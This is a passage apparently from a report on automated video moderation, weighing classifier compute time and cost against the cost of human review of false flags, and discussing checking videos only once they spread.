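VSG-Safe has a small classifier, with 9.7 million parameters, but building the scene graph takes longer than running the classifier. The whole system needs 0.124 seconds per frame, so processing all 150 frames of the six-second P then W would take about 19 seconds. Zhang and colleagues name real-time detection as a goal for future work. Wang and colleagues' smaller trained models would take little compute to run, but they gained the least from the second stage of training.

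Reviewing wrong flags costs more than running the model if the model is cheap enough. If a reviewer spends one minute on each flag, 16,000 wrong flags take about 267 hours, or $5,300 at an assumed $20 an hour. Running Gemma 4 12B on the same million uploads would cost about $1,060.

A platform could reduce both computing and wrong flags by waiting to check a video until it begins to spread. Suppose 2 per cent of uploads reach 1,000 views. Checking only those would cut the computing by a factor of 50 and, at the same false-alarm rate, leave 320 wrong flags per million uploads instead of 16,000. The filter could also use viewers' comments, as KuaiMod already does. But 1,000 people would see each accusation before it was checked, and a video accusing a man might never be checked if it reached only his neighbours.
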